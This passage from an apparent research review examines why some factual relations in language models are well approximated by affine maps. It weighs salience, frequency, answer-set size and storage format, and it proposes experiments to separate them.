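Across 28 relations, the lens score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when any one type of subject was left out.

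Subtracting sᵢ removes whatever the subject shares with the reference entities, which can include the answer. For a group of French speakers, the median rank of "French" was 47 with eight non-French references and 665 with eight French ones. A version of the lens without the subtraction avoids this problem and predicted faithfulness about equally well (0.77).

Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a relation is close to affine when its answer is salient, meaning that the subject alone readily evokes it. To check this, they had OLMo write freely about each subject and counted how often the answer appeared. The lens tended to rank answers higher in relations where they appeared more often (a correlation of 0.57 over 14 relations). But the map is much more faithful for countries' capitals than for stars' constellations, even though the capital appeared only 29% of the time and the constellation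 48%.

The main correlation calls for caution for several reasons. The lens is an averaged Jacobian applied to the subject's hidden state, so it shares much of its method with the LRE, and both may fail on the same subjects for the same technical reason. Rohweder and colleagues also chose the LRE's layer and scaling factor from 36 combinations using the same subjects they scored. The correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69 in the six other models, and from 0.24 to 0.73 in Qwen3-8B depending on the wording of the neutral prompt. In Qwen3-8B, applying the output head directly to the subject's hidden state gave a higher correlation (0.79) than the lens did with any of these wordings.

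The result also depends on tokenization details. The correlation was 0.42 before Rohweder and colleagues corrected the spacing error in the two relations about presidents' years.

Salience should also predict which facts within a relation fit the map, but here the lens did poorly. The correlation between the answer's rank under the lens and its rank under the LRE ranged from −0.40 to 0.66, with a median of 0.24. Rohweder and colleagues blame two problems in the dataset:

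- **Uninformative first tokens:** in six of the 47 relations, more than a quarter of the objects share their first token with another object. The share is 61% for mothers and 45% for universities.
- **Confused names:** the model may associate a name with someone or something else. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the lens's top token was "whistlebl", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on whistleblowing. For the star "rho01 Cnc", it gave words about machining, because CNC also stands for computerized numerical control.

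### The number of possible answers

A map with only a few answers to choose from can be right without extracting much from the subject. This probably explains why the relation between landmarks and continents scores 92% although the lens ranks the continent only about 270th. By contrast, almost every person in the dataset has a different father, and the maps for that relation do even worse than the lens predicts. The same is true of the relation between companies and their chief executives, which failed most clearly in GPT-J.

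However, the number of subjects per answer was only weakly correlated with faithfulness (0.36), and controlling for it raised the lens's correlation slightly, to 0.76. Each capital belongs to only one country, yet the country-to-capital relation is among the most faithful. Rohweder and colleagues also checked whether common tokens are easier to predict, using the probability that the model gives each answer after generic text. That probability was almost uncorrelated with faithfulness (−0.11).

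### Facts stored in the subject or in the weights

An affine map can work on new subjects only if their vectors already contain the answer in a consistent form. Ravfogel and colleagues describe one such form. Suppose a network has to learn R relations among N entities. It can give each entity a code of 6 log₂ N entries, each 1 or −1, and build a subject's embedding by stacking the codes of its R answers. With one more entry to mark the relation, the dimension is

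d = 6R log₂ N + 1

The logarithm appears because each additional entry doubles the number of possible codes. The factor of 6 leaves enough room to keep the codes well apart. For 4,096 entities and 16 relations, d is 1,153.

A small MLP then selects the code for the relation in the question. To each entry v of each code, it applies

[v − f]₊ − [−v − f]₊

where the brackets turn negative values into zero, and f is 0 for the requested relation and at least 2 for the others. If f = 0, the result is v. If f = 2, both brackets are zero, because v is only 1 or −1. The selector as a whole is not linear, but for any one relation it always picks out the same entries, which a fixed matrix can also do. Every relation therefore has an exact linear map.

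The alternative is to store facts in the weights. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact if the number of parameters in either its attention layer or its MLP grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. A simple memory of this kind is the matrix

W = Σᵢ oᵢ sᵢᵀ

If the subject vectors have length 1 and are nearly at right angles to each other, multiplying W by sⱼ gives approximately oⱼ. This map is also linear, but it works only for facts already in the sum. When subject vectors are random, they contain no information about the answers, so a map fitted to some subjects cannot predict the answers for others.

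Ravfogel and colleagues compared the two forms by training networks with either learned embeddings or fixed random ones. Both kinds of network could memorize 16 relations among 4,096 entities, but they needed 128 dimensions with learned embeddings and 512 with fixed ones. Separate linear maps recovered the answers for new subjects almost perfectly from learned embeddings and no better than chance from fixed ones.

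The two forms also differed in the test with swapped facts. The frozen MLP could retrieve the new facts in networks trained with learned embeddings, but its accuracy was near chance in networks trained with fixed embeddings.

Networks with learned embeddings and those with fixed embeddings also make different mistakes when they have too few dimensions. At an accuracy of 55–59%, 84% of the errors with learned embeddings were correct answers for the same subject but a different relation, compared with 39% with fixed embeddings.

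In pretrained models, the evidence is only correlational. Maps trained on many examples from Llama-3.1-8B ranked the right token first for 86% of questions about the languages a person speaks, but for only 35% of questions about a place of birth. So relations differ even when the maps aren't computed with the Jacobian method. Maps from middle and late layers worked best, and maps from the input embeddings did considerably worse. Rohweder and colleagues point out that the two forms of storage can coexist, with early layers looking up a subject's attributes and adding them to its hidden state, and later layers selecting among them.

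The relations in the synthetic networks didn't divide into easy and hard ones, so we can't use them to explain why relations in real networks do. But linear maps worked even though every relation had 4,096 possible answers, each belonging to a single subject. A large set of unique answers therefore does not in itself prevent a relation from being linear.

### Would an equivalent model have the same linear relations?

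One might suspect that a relation is linear in one model and not in another by accident, since many internal representations can produce the same predictions. Marconato and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this cannot happen. Take two models that give every next token the same probability after every text. If their final hidden states f and f′ use all the available dimensions and have the same number of them, then f = Mf′ for some invertible matrix M. Suppose a relation is linear in the first model, so that the state after the question is Af + b, where f is the state before it. Then in the second model the state after the question is

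M⁻¹(AMf′ + b) = (M⁻¹AM)f′ + M⁻¹b

which is also an affine function of the state before it. The general theorem allows different numbers of dimensions, but it applies only if the linear structure lies in the part of the space that affects the predictions. Outside that part, one model can distort its representations in any way without changing its output.

The theorem applies only if the two models share a vocabulary and give exactly equal probabilities, which separately trained models don't do. It also concerns final hidden states, while LREs start from earlier layers. Valer and colleagues found that linearity differed between Llama and Gemma, which is compatible with the theorem because the two models make different predictions. The theorem does suggest that the explanation lies in what a model has learned to predict, and so partly in its training data.

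*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) examines why linear structure arises at all, using a simplified model of text in which hidden concepts influence the next token. In this model, the next-token prediction objective, combined with gradient descent's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well, favours linear representations of the concepts. Networks trained on simulated data developed linear representations, and experiments on LLaMA-2 confirmed some of the theory's other predictions. Merullo, Smith and colleagues note that one of the proof's conditions concerns frequency, as the csPMI theorem does for word embeddings. However, a general pressure towards linearity would apply to every relation, so it does not explain why some are closer to affine than others.

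### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Each explanation has some support and at least one result that it does not account for:

| Explanation | A relation should be closer to affine if | Result it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Subject and object often occur together | A correlation of only 0.46 in OLMo-3-7B |
| Salience | The subject alone evokes the answer | Weak predictions for individual facts |
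| Size of the answer set | Many subjects share a few answers | High faithfulness for capitals |
| Storage format | The subject's vector holds the answer as a separate part | Differences between relations in the same model |

Frequency and salience are hard to separate in existing text. In OLMo's training data, the share of the subject's documents that also mention the object predicted faithfulness about as well (0.45) as the number of documents that mention both. Researchers could separate them by training small models on invented facts. Suppose two groups of subjects each appear with their objects 1,000 times, but the first group appears nowhere else, while the second appears in 99,000 other passages. The two groups should have equally good maps if the number of joint mentions matters, but the first group's maps should be better if salience does.

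Researchers could use the same models to test whether the size of the answer set matters, by giving some relations ten possible answers and others thousands, with equal exposure to each fact. They could also run a test that needs no training, using the existing maps to choose among the same number of full names for every relation. If the maps still scored far lower on fathers than on sports, the number of candidates could not be the main reason.

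Testing the storage format requires changing hidden states in pretrained models. If a subject's state holds separate attributes, editing a musician's instrument should not change the model's answers about birthplace and native language. Stars and their constellations would be a useful comparison, because OLMo-7B recalls many of these rare facts but the fitted map accounts for them poorly. If no affine map trained on many examples could recover the constellation from the star's hidden state at any layer, that would be evidence that the model retrieves it in some other way.
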